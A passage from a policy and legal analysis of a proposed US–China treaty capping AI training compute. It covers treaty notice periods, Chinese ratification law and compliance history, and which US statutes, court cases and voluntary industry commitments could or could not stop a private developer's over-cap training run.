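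He would also limit the treaty to five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, such as progress in preventing catastrophic misuse and loss of control. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. But a known end date would give developers time to prepare for much larger runs.

Governments can also use a notice period to prepare. The United States broke ground on missile defence silos in Alaska two days after the ABM Treaty ended, and tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after leaving the INF Treaty. Even a 12-month notice period would protect China much less if American developers could use it to build data centres and China could not keep up.

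A notice period for withdrawal also does little if a government can suspend its obligations at once. Trump did so under the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019, the day he gave six months' notice, and Russia followed within a day. An AI treaty would still need to permit a quick response to cheating, so it could allow immediate suspension only for a few specified breaches, including the expulsion of inspectors. If a government then did what Russia did under New START, ending inspections but keeping to the limits, its rival could resume training the same day.

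## What China treats as binding, and what it would believe

China would also have to approve a training cap. Its legislature formally votes on major treaties, as the US Senate does, but the Communist Party's leaders decide the outcome beforehand. Chinese ratification can therefore be very quick, though it reveals much less about domestic support than 67 Senate votes would.

### Who approves an agreement in China

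Under China's 1990 law on treaty procedure, the State Council, the country's cabinet, concludes agreements with other countries. The step after signature depends on the agreement's subject.

| Route | Agreements covered | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification | Political treaties, borders, extradition, anything that conflicts with Chinese law, and anything the parties agree to ratify | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress |
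| Approval | Other agreements for which the State Council or the parties require approval | The State Council |
| Filing | Agreements that need neither | The body that signs, which then files the text |

The National People's Congress has almost 3,000 members and meets for a week or two each year. Its Standing Committee, with about 170 members, handles most business in between. A cap might go to the committee because it conflicted with an existing Chinese law. American negotiators could also ensure a vote by writing a ratification requirement into the text. A joint statement with no legal force needs no vote, because the 1990 law covers only treaties, agreements and similar documents.

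Chinese law explicitly gives the party a role in treaty-making. Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022) describes rules, in force since January 2023, that require officials to report treaties involving vital national interests to the party's Central Committee before concluding them. A limit on advanced AI would almost certainly qualify. The 2023 Foreign Relations Law, published in English as Xinhua's *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023), puts all foreign relations under the party's "centralized and overall leadership". It also has a central foreign affairs body make policy and supervise how ministries carry it out. Xi Jinping chairs that body, so a treaty that reached the Standing Committee would already have his support.

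### How fast China can ratify

The Standing Committee usually meets every two months. In 2026 it met from 23 to 26 June, according to Xinhua's *Top legislature schedules standing committee session for late June* (2026), and again from 25 to 28 August. NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) records that the committee's leaders called the August session only a week before it opened. The committee can also meet between regular sessions, as it did in July 2023 to replace the foreign minister.

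| Agreement | China signed | Standing Committee approved | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention creating a mediation organisation in Hong Kong | 30 May 2025 | Late June 2025 | About four weeks |
| Agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization | 16 July 2026 | By 10 November 2026 | Less than four months |
| High-seas biodiversity agreement | 20 September 2023 | 28 October 2025 | 25 months |
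| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 24 September 1996 | Never | More than 30 years |

China itself promoted the two fastest agreements. The mediation convention needed only three ratifications, and IOMed's *The Convention on the Establishment of the International Organization for Mediation* (2025) records that it entered into force on 29 August 2025, 91 days after signature. China was the first of 38 founding members to approve the AI organisation, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement behind that organisation is a weak precedent for a cap, because the organisation will concentrate on practical partnerships and helping poorer countries use AI.

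China took longer to ratify the high-seas agreement. According to The Star's *China deposits with UN its instrument of ratification* (2025), it took part in the negotiations from the start and signed on the first possible day. It ratified two years later.

The State Council can also act quickly. A Foreign Ministry list of China's treaty actions shows that China accepted two amendments to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals on 30 January 2010, and that they bound China 199 days later. But other governments had adopted those amendments in 1997 and 1999. On either route, most of the delay comes before the leadership decides.

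If the two presidents signed a cap on 1 July 2027, the Standing Committee could approve it at its usual late August session. China would then wait for the Senate, probably for many months.

### A treaty's place in Chinese law

Chinese lawyers have long disagreed about how treaties fit into domestic law. Zhao (2010), in *国际条约在中国法律体系中的地位*, argued that treaties rank below the constitution but above ordinary statutes, and that courts can apply some directly while others need legislation first. Article 30 of the Foreign Relations Law partly answered the question by providing that a treaty must not contravene the constitution, but it does not rank treaties against other laws. According to the legislature's legal opinion on the draft, the law was the first Chinese statute to define how treaties relate to the constitution.

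Article 30 also commits China to carry out its treaties in good faith, but Article 31 adds that applying a treaty "shall not undermine the sovereignty of the State, national security and public interests". An official who wanted to stop observing an AI cap could cite Article 31, though that would not excuse a breach under international law. Article 31 also requires no notice, unlike the supreme-interests clauses in arms control treaties.

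Leaving a treaty is formally harder for China than for the United States. Under the 1990 law, the government must withdraw by the same procedure it used to join, so ending a ratified cap would take another Standing Committee vote. But if Xi wanted to leave, the committee would be very unlikely to stop him, and the vote would mainly give other countries some public warning.

China's rule on treaty languages could be more useful. Its two-party treaties must have equally authoritative texts in Chinese and the other country's language, and the parties can add a text in a third language to settle disagreements. A binding agreement would therefore force negotiators to resolve differences in wording, like those in the September 2026 announcements, before signing.

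### Weapons treaties

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 9 March 1992. The treaty forbids China to help other countries build nuclear weapons, or to sell them certain nuclear equipment unless inspectors can monitor its use. In 1994 and 1995 a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, a centrifuge part, to a Pakistani laboratory that inspectors could not visit. China said its nuclear cooperation with Pakistan was peaceful. American officials did not establish that senior Chinese leaders had known of the sale. They imposed no sanctions after China promised in May 1996 not to assist uninspected facilities.

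The treaty does not cap China's arsenal. The Pentagon estimates that China had more than 600 warheads in 2024, up from a little over 200 in 2020. Critics say this growth goes against the treaty's duty to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. China answers that the United States and Russia have far more warheads and should cut theirs first.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, since it bans the weapons outright and requires inspections. China ratified it on 25 April 1997, declared a small former weapons programme that it said it had dismantled, and has since received hundreds of inspections. In recent years the US State Department has said it cannot certify Chinese compliance, because of research on toxins and drug-based agents that could have military uses. China denies having a weapons programme.

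China also invokes the convention against others. At a press conference on 26 November 2026, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun urged Japan to speed up the destruction of chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. He demanded that Japan fulfil both the convention and a memorandum between the two governments.

China has signed but not ratified the test ban treaty. It carried out its last announced nuclear test on 29 July 1996, declared a moratorium the next day and signed the treaty that September. In February 2026 an American official accused it of a secret test in June 2020. China denied this, and the treaty's monitoring organisation said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time. Its network can miss very small explosions, so the accusation remains unresolved. If the accusation is false, China has kept to an unratified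 treaty for thirty years. However, it had finished a series of tests just before signing, so it gave up less by stopping.

### Missile exports and cyber theft

China made its promises on missile exports without a treaty. In February 1992 it told the United States in writing that it would follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of countries that restrict such sales. In August 1993 the United States concluded that China had sent Pakistan parts for the M-11 missile, and imposed sanctions. China denied breaking its promise and said the M-11 fell outside the guidelines, which covered missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km.

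In October 1994, China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of that performance, even if a particular version had a shorter range, and the United States lifted the sanctions. China made a broader promise in November 2000 and published export control regulations in August 2002. The United States has continued to penalise Chinese companies for missile-related sales, particularly to Iran and Pakistan. China's conduct seems to have improved, but only after repeated sanctions and a clearer definition. An AI cap could cause a similar argument over whether several linked training runs count as one.

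The 2015 understanding on hacking succeeded for a shorter time. On 25 September, Xi and Barack Obama each promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets online to help their own companies. The security company FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline began in 2014, before the promises, and American indictments of Chinese officers and threats of sanctions may have contributed. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the understanding, and in December prosecutors charged two men they linked to China's Ministry of State Security. China called the accusations fabricated and said the United States was itself a major hacker.

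### The Phase One trade deal

The Phase One deal was a binding agreement that Donald Trump concluded without a vote in Congress. China signed it on 15 January 2020 and promised, among other things, to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels.

Using trade statistics, the economist Chad Bown found that China's total purchases came to about $289 billion by the end of 2021, or 57 percent of the roughly $502 billion it had promised. China therefore bought none of the additional $200 billion. It reached 83 percent of its target for farm goods and 37 percent for energy.

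China blamed the shortfall on the pandemic, disrupted shipping and American export restrictions. The pandemic explains some of it, especially in travel and aircraft, but the targets would have been ambitious even in normal years. China did carry out many of the deal's changes to food safety and financial rules, which mattered more to its own consumers and banks than a purchasing quota did.

The deal was binding and anyone could read the monthly trade figures, so neither legal form nor measurement was the problem. Its text allowed the United States to respond with proportionate measures such as tariffs, but Joe Biden's administration criticised the shortfall without using that remedy. A cap with excellent monitoring could fail in the same way if the government that found a violation did not want to act on it.

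### Hong Kong and the South China Sea

Critics who say China ignores even ratified treaties usually cite two cases. The first is the Sino-British Joint Declaration, signed in December 1984 and ratified the next May, in which China stated that Hong Kong would keep its social and economic systems, its courts and its freedoms for 50 years after 1997. In June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law that Hong Kong's legislature had not passed. Britain announced in March 2021 that China was in continuing non-compliance with the declaration.

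In 2017 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the Sino-British Joint Declaration was a historical document with no practical significance. China argues that the section on Hong Kong's future sets out Chinese policy and is not a promise to Britain, and that Britain has had no right to supervise the city since 1997. Britain replies that the two governments registered the declaration with the United Nations as a treaty and agreed in its seventh paragraph to implement all of it. Britain has the better argument on the text, but the treaty provides for no court or inspectorate that could decide the dispute.

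The second case did have a tribunal. China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, and the Philippines brought a claim under it in 2013. On 12 July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. China had refused to take part and called the ruling "null and void".

China says the case was really about who owns the islands, which the convention does not cover, and about sea boundaries, which China had excluded from arbitration in 2006. The arbitrators considered and rejected both objections, and the convention gives a tribunal the power to decide its own jurisdiction. China still insists that it observes the convention and that only the award is invalid.

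China objected to outside judgement in both disputes, and it has continued to avoid it. When China ratified the mediation convention, it declared that it would not take its World Trade Organization disputes to the new body, even though a mediator cannot impose a decision (IOMed, 2025). An AI treaty that sent disputes to an international court would therefore be hard to negotiate and might not work. A joint commission, like the one in New START, would suit Chinese practice better, although a government can refuse to meet, as Russia did.

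### Would Beijing believe Washington?

Chinese officials have their own complaints about broken American promises, and the oldest concern Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, Ronald Reagan's administration said it intended to reduce arms sales to the island gradually. Ten years later, George H. W. Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters. China considers this and many later sales violations of the communiqué. American officials answer that the communiqué is a statement of policy, and that Reagan made the reductions depend on China's peaceful intentions towards Taiwan.

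China nonetheless treats such political documents as lasting obligations. It makes similar demands of Japan, whose relations with China rest on one ratified treaty and three joint statements. At Guo's press conference on 20 November 2026, a reporter asked about the Japanese prime minister's assurance that the status of these "four political documents" had not changed, and Guo spoke of abiding by all four. A political commitment on AI would therefore probably mean more to China than the American legal definition suggests, at least when China accuses the other side of breaking it.

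In Lima in November 2024, Xi complained to Biden that if the United States said one thing and did another, it would damage its own image and trust between the two countries. Biden had two months left in office, and his administration's Geneva channel for AI talks did not continue under his successor.

Chinese officials do not appear to have asked publicly for a Senate vote on an AI agreement, and they have reasons both to want one and to avoid one. When they criticise the United States for quitting agreements, they often mention the INF Treaty alongside the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement, so they know that Senate approval did not keep the United States in that treaty.

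They have also seen Congress delay an agreement. The two governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 1985, and Congress allowed it to take effect but attached conditions to American exports. Further restrictions followed the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and the exports could not begin until March 1998, more than twelve years after the signing.

But China pays attention to American ratification. Its Standing Committee approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 1996, yet China did not deposit its ratification until 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States and one day after the Senate vote. It may simply have been meeting the deadline for becoming an original member, four days later. Many analysts also think China is waiting for the Senate to approve the nuclear test ban treaty before ratifying it.

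Chinese officials also use American non-ratification in argument. When the United States supported a joint bid by Chile and Belgium to host the secretariat of the high-seas agreement, Guo said the United States "has no say" because it had joined neither that agreement nor the law of the sea convention (his press conference of 25 November 2026). If China ratified an AI treaty and the Senate did not, Washington could expect the same reply.

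In current trade talks, China relies more on reciprocal concessions than on an agreement's legal form. In a question at Guo's press conference on 6 November 2026, a Reuters reporter described China's position as being that it would buy more American farm goods only if both countries carried out an agreed swap of tariff cuts, worth $30 billion on each side. When another reporter asked later that month about new American tariffs, Guo called on both countries to carry out what the two presidents had agreed, without mentioning Congress.

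Under this approach, each country would take a visible step to limit AI, check the other's step, and then take the next. China would probably learn more from an American statute that already restrained developers, or from idle chips that its inspectors could count, than from a signature on an agreement. A Senate vote for a treaty would help most if Congress passed the statute along with it.

### Who in Beijing could carry out a cap?

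Even a sincere Chinese promise would need an agency able to enforce it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written after the Beijing summit of May 2026, concludes that neither country has one. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who can test advanced models lack power over developers, while the powerful agencies cannot test models.

| Job under a cap | Most likely Chinese body | Main weakness |
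|---|---|---|
| Licensing models | Cyberspace Administration of China | Its system clears AI services for public use, not training |
| Tracking chips and data centres | National Development and Reform Commission, and the industry ministry | Both also promote the AI industry |
| Investigating companies | Ministry of Public Security | Its expertise is in cybersecurity |
| Testing models | Shanghai AI Laboratory and similar institutes | They cannot give orders to developers |
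| Restraining military projects | Central Military Commission | It is outside the civilian chain of command |
| Dealing with Washington | Foreign and commerce ministries | They cannot direct the other bodies |

China's Cyberspace Administration already requires security assessments from companies that offer large language models. But the country's rules on generative AI exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so a developer could train a very large model without a security assessment. The government would need a new rule that applied before training began.

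American officials might also look for a Chinese counterpart to their testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The closest match by name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025. According to the Asia Society, the association is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. It does no testing itself, but several of its members do.

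The Foreign Ministry represents China in talks on AI but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that oversee the industry. A Chinese diplomat could therefore agree to inspections that the security services later obstructed. The Asia Society names Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science and technology policy, among the people whose support would matter. American negotiators would have some reason to ask for evidence that the party leadership had ordered the security and planning bodies to cooperate, as well as a ministry's signature.

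The gap is probably less serious for a training-compute limit than for rules based on what a model can do. To enforce a compute limit, officials would need to find chips, read meters and inspect data centres, and China's planning and industry agencies already deal with that equipment. The Asia Society expects the talks to be a process of at least one to two years, leading to expert channels, political oversight and narrow measures on risks such as cyberattacks and biological misuse, rather than a single arms control treaty.

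### Form, interest and inspection

The Chinese cases can be sorted by how burdensome compliance was for Beijing and how easily outsiders could check it. The burden ratings are rough judgements.

| Promise | Form | Cost of complying | Could outsiders check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Ratified treaty | Low | Yes, largely | Mostly kept, with American doubts about research |
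| Nuclear testing | Signed treaty | Low at first | Yes, except very small tests | Apparently kept, with one disputed accusation |
| Missile exports | Political commitment | Moderate | Partly | Disputed at first, then tightened |
| Cyber theft | Political commitment | High | Partly | A fall, then renewed accusations |
| Phase One purchases | Executive agreement | High | Yes | Missed by a wide margin |
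| Hong Kong | Ratified treaty | High | Yes | Broken, according to Britain |
| South China Sea award | Ruling under a ratified treaty | High | Yes | Rejected |

An agreement's legal form is a poor predictor of how well China has kept it. Ratified treaties are among both the best kept and the worst kept, and China has apparently kept an unratified test ban better than a binding trade deal. The burden of complying fits the record much better, though it is easy to call a promise burdensome after a government has broken it. These seven prominent cases also can't represent the thousands of routine agreements China has made, most of which nobody disputes.

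Inspection alone does not predict compliance either, since China's three clearest failures were visible to other countries. Inspection worked better when the other side was ready to respond, as Washington was over missile exports. China would find a cap burdensome, so its compliance would depend mainly on whether it expected American developers to stop training too, and to resume if inspectors caught a Chinese violation.

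## Whether a limit could bind private developers without new legislation

Governments would sign a training cap, but private companies train most of the leading models. If an American company exceeded the cap, China could hold the United States responsible, although the company had made no commitment. To stop the company, the president would need either an agreement that American courts enforce as law or an existing statute that covers training.

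*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys current statutes and concludes that a full system for licensing advanced AI would almost certainly need new legislation. The same statutes are also poorly suited to the smaller task of stopping a single training run.

### When a treaty is American law

The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but American courts directly enforce only self-executing provisions. The leading modern case is *Medellín v. Texas*. José Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, and the police had not told him that he could contact his consulate, as a treaty required. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then told state courts to comply.

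The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that Texas did not have to obey either the International Court of Justice's judgment or President Bush's memorandum. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the majority read those words as a promise that the political branches would act later. Congress had not acted, and Bush could not turn the promise into domestic law with a memorandum. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of an international obligation that its own courts would not enforce.

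A training cap could fail in the same way. Treaties usually place duties on governments, so the text would probably require each country to prevent training runs above the limit. An American judge could easily read that as a task for Congress. Negotiators could instead write that no company may train a model above the limit, but the Senate might still consent on condition that the treaty is not self-executing. Even an enforceable ban might have no criminal penalties without a statute.

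It is also unsettled whether Congress must pass the necessary law, and no court has decided the question. The Congressional Research Service traces the dispute to the 1790s, when Alexander Hamilton argued that the House had to fund a treaty with Britain and James Madison argued that it could refuse.

If Congress did pass a law, it would have to define the banned training runs precisely. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had charged a woman under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention for spreading toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court presumed that Congress had not meant to take over ordinary local crime, and read the law narrowly enough to exclude her conduct. A developer would look for similar gaps in an AI statute.

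### Executive agreements in court

Presidents have won several cases about agreements that the Senate never approved, but those cases mostly concerned old claims for money or property.

| Case | What the president had agreed | What the Supreme Court allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Belmont* (1937) | The Soviet Union assigned its claims to Russian assets in America to the United States | The government could claim a Russian company's deposit at a New York bank, whatever state policy was |
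| *United States v. Pink* (1942) | The same | The government could claim the assets of a Russian insurer's New York branch |
| *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) | Iran freed American hostages, and claims against Iran went to a tribunal | The president could suspend an engineering company's lawsuit against Iran |
| *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) | Germany set up a fund for victims of the Nazis | California could not force insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the war |

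A president who capped AI training by a sole executive agreement would cite all four claims cases. But those cases involved settlements of claims against foreign governments, which presidents had been making since the 1790s and Congress had long accepted. Judges could also give effect to the settlements by closing a lawsuit or setting aside a state law. A training cap would forbid a company with no claim against China to use its own computers in otherwise lawful ways, and officials would have to monitor the company and punish violations. In *Medellín* the Supreme Court described the claims cases as involving "a narrow set of circumstances".

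A less famous case about potatoes is a closer analogy to a training cap. In 1948 the United States and Canada agreed that Canadian seed potatoes would not enter the American market as food. An importer, Guy W. Capps, Inc., promised to respect this but sold its potatoes to a grocery chain, and the government sued. A federal appeals court ruled against the government in 1953 because the president had bypassed a procedure Congress had set for restricting farm imports. The Supreme Court later upheld the result on other grounds, so the case is a limited precedent. Even so, lower courts have treated sole executive agreements as inferior to federal statutes on subjects the Constitution gives to Congress, including commerce.

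### Export controls

If the agreement is not itself enforceable, the president's lawyers would search existing statutes for authority to enforce the limit. Export controls are the obvious place to start, because the Commerce Department already uses them to restrict AI chips and can act quickly. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia a letter that immediately required a licence for certain chip exports to China and Russia.

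Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, although permanent residents are exempt. The department could in theory require a licence before foreign researchers worked on training methods for models above the cap. It could also try to make the cap a condition of licences for chips bound for American-owned data centres abroad.

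But a company that trained a model in Texas with American staff would export nothing. It would need a licence only if it later sent the model or its controlled technology abroad. Export controls could therefore make an illegal training run less profitable without stopping it.

The president's authority here also comes from Congress. Khawam (2026) notes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that Congress has passed four comprehensive laws since 1949 on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. In January 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress review sales of some advanced chips to China and would ban sales of the most powerful ones. If the bill became law, a president would have less freedom to offer chips to China in return for a cap.

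### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Joe Biden's administration used the act to propose that American cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those training powerful models.

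The act applies much more clearly to a foreign customer renting American chips than to an American company using its own. Government lawyers might argue that a developer's foreign shareholders or its chips from Taiwan bring it under the act. But that reading would cover nearly every large American company, and a court would probably hesitate to accept it. The act also exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Donald Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020, and a developer could claim that it covers a trained model.

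On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not let a president impose tariffs. Trump had relied on the power it gives presidents to "regulate" imports. The decision does not directly rule out an AI order, because the act expressly allows a president to prohibit transactions but never mentions tariffs. But it suggests that the justices will not read the act's general language as covering a major new policy, even when the president invokes an emergency and foreign affairs.

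Commerce also has rules on information technology supply chains, resting largely on the same act, that let it ban technology from companies controlled by "foreign adversaries", including China. The department used them in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software. It could try to use them to keep Chinese models or equipment out of American data centres, but the rules would not cover an American developer using Nvidia chips.

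### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to let the government direct industry during the Korean War. Its main powers were due to expire in September 2025, so any order under them would depend on a later extension.

Title I of the act comes closest to letting the president stop a domestic run. It allows the president to put government contracts ahead of private ones and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Bullock and colleagues suggest that officials could use it to allocate scarce chips only to developers that met safety conditions, or to order a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. A president might therefore try to fill a data centre with urgent government work so that it had no capacity for the banned run.

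They consider this unlikely and call it unprecedentedly aggressive. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the pandemic, the government used the Defense Production Act to speed up production of masks and ventilators, whereas a training cap would reduce production. If officials had no real need for the government work, a judge might also suspect that it was a pretext.

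The Defense Production Act is more useful for learning about large training runs than for stopping them. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, and Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on the training and safety testing of powerful models. Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025, but a president could issue a similar one. That would give China some assurance that the US government knew about large runs.

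Section 708 could help companies that wanted to comply, but it does not force anyone to join an agreement. It protects companies from antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. Rival developers that jointly limited their products would otherwise risk a lawsuit. Bullock and colleagues mention an agreed pause, or an agreed pace for increasing the size of training runs, as possible uses.

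### Contracts, nuclear secrets and other powers

The federal government could also refuse to buy AI from companies that exceed the cap and write the limit into new contracts. This would matter to a developer with large government sales, but a company that expected a decisive commercial lead might give up the contracts. A condition covering all of a contractor's private business would also face legal challenges. When Biden required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19, several courts blocked the rule as beyond his purchasing powers.

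The other candidates are narrower still.

| Power | What it could do | Why it would probably not stop a run |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Restrict nuclear weapons information that a model contains or produces | Most training involves no such information |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Perhaps shut down computers and servers in a national emergency | It dates from 1934, and its wording may cover only certain radio devices |
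| Federal Trade Commission rules on deception | Penalise a company that publicly promises to observe a cap and then breaks it | A company that made no promise would not have deceived anyone |
| Review of foreign investment | Block or undo a foreign stake in a developer | It covers the investment and not the training |

### Major questions and free speech

A developer that challenged an order under any of these statutes would probably invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. A training cap would easily be important enough, since it would restrict the main business of some of the world's most valuable companies.

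The tariff case left it unclear how the doctrine applies to presidents. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on it, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The dissenters would have given the president more latitude in foreign affairs. A developer could win under either of the majority's approaches, because none of the existing statutes mentions limits on domestic AI training.

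Unpassed bills might also help the developer. In *West Virginia*, the Court noted that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a September proposal for a permanent ban and a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. A developer's lawyers could argue that such a bill would be unnecessary if the president already had the power to restrict training.

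A developer could also argue that a cap violates the First Amendment. In the 1990s, federal courts ruled against export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software, because computer code can be speech. Model weights, the internal numbers that training produces, are harder to defend as speech because people cannot read them. A training cap is easier for the government to defend than a ban on publication, because it would limit how much computation a developer uses, whatever the model is about, and would leave researchers free to discuss their methods. In January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law, which suggests that judges will accept some burden on speech when Congress gives serious security reasons.

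### What developers have accepted voluntarily

Current American rules leave frontier training almost entirely to the companies. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

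The order does not limit the size of a training run. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for this language. Some people involved wanted mandatory reviews, but David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, secured a voluntary system and a shorter testing period.

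Section 3(c) does not cancel the president's powers under other laws, and he could revoke the order at any time. But while the order remains in place, a developer could cite Section 3(c) as evidence that the administration had not meant to claim a licensing power.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had not seen the details before a briefing, and the White House would not say whether it planned to publish them, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*).

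On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and use, for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons
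- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

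The accord does not cap training. Its audits could still help if the companies later accepted a cap, because an outside auditor who already checked a developer's training controls could also check its computing records. But China would have little reason to rely on an auditor chosen and paid by the developer.

A company that refuses to join the June framework can release its model without a government review. A company that abandons the September accord faces no stated penalty, though it could lose customers or the president's goodwill. If it kept advertising audits it had stopped, the Federal Trade Commission might accuse it of deception. None of these consequences would reliably stop a developer that expected a very large gain from one more training run.

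### A company contests an order to stop

Suppose the United States and China have agreed on a cap of 10^27 FLOP, and an American developer starts a run three times that size on 500,000 H100 chips. The run would pass the cap in a little over three weeks at the chip speeds Koopmanschap and Barten assume. On the second day, the commerce secretary orders the company to stop, and the company asks a federal judge to block the order.

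The judge would consider whether the company was likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, and what would serve the public interest. The company would argue that it could never recover a lost lead, and the government would respond that it could not undo the training. The judge could grant a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts up to 14 days, and extend it for another 14. In that time, the run could pass the cap before a full hearing.

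A company challenging a limit imposed under a sole executive agreement would probably win. The government would first cite *Belmont* and *Dames & Moore*. The company would respond with *Medellín*, *Capps* (the potato case) and *Youngstown* (the steel seizure case), and might add that the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 forbids the agreement. The government would then fall back on the Defense Production Act, and the company would invoke the major questions doctrine.

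Because the Supreme Court restricted nationwide injunctions in 2025, the ruling might protect only the company that sued, but rivals could quickly file the same claim. The government could ask higher courts to suspend the ruling, perhaps within days. If that request failed, the run would continue and the United States would break its promise to China. The company could also ignore the order without suing, and prosecutors would have no clear offence to charge.

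**Under a congressional-executive agreement**, the result would depend on what Congress had passed. An act that banned runs above 10^27 FLOP, authorized Commerce to stop them and set penalties would remove most of the company's objections. The company could still dispute how officials had counted the operations, claim a violation of free speech or demand compensation. A court would probably not block the order, and the company could face heavy fines if it continued the run.

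If Congress approved the agreement but passed no law to implement it, whether the limit bound private developers would be a closer question. Such an agreement can rank equally with a federal statute, but lower courts have assumed that it must be self-executing before judges will enforce it. A text that required "each party" to prevent large training runs might therefore give the commerce secretary no power over a private developer.

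**Under a Senate-ratified treaty**, the judge would again look for a statute. If Congress had passed an implementing law, the case would go much as it would under a congressional-executive agreement with a statutory ban. If it had not, the company would rely on *Medellín* and probably win, even if the Senate had approved the treaty unanimously. The treaty might strengthen the government's reading of an ambiguous older statute, but it could not easily substitute for a statute where none existed.

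Congress could also prevent a developer from finishing the run while judges considered the case. The TikTok law sent challenges straight to a federal appeals court in Washington, and the Supreme Court gave its final ruling less than nine months after Biden signed it. Even that would be far too slow for a ten-week training run, so an AI statute could require the developer to pause as soon as it received an order, guarantee it a hearing within a few days, and compensate it if the order proved unlawful.

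### How Beijing could stop a run

China's government would face fewer legal obstacles at home. After the United States again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy it. When the United States approved the more powerful H200 that December, Chinese officials called emergency meetings and told large technology companies to pause their orders, Khawam reports. Beijing could do this without a new statute, even though the companies badly needed computing power.

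Officials could use the same kind of instruction to stop a training run. A Chinese company can sue a government agency in some circumstances, but it would be very unlikely to challenge a decision by the party leadership. The government can also punish a company in other ways. In November 2020, for example, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, two days before trading was due to begin.

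The chip cases are still an imperfect guide to a cap. Beijing was protecting its own chipmakers and bargaining for better terms, so the restriction served its industrial policy. A cap would hold back developers that the same officials want to succeed, so they might enforce it less eagerly. Officials can also issue and withdraw an informal instruction without announcing it, and American inspectors might never see its text.

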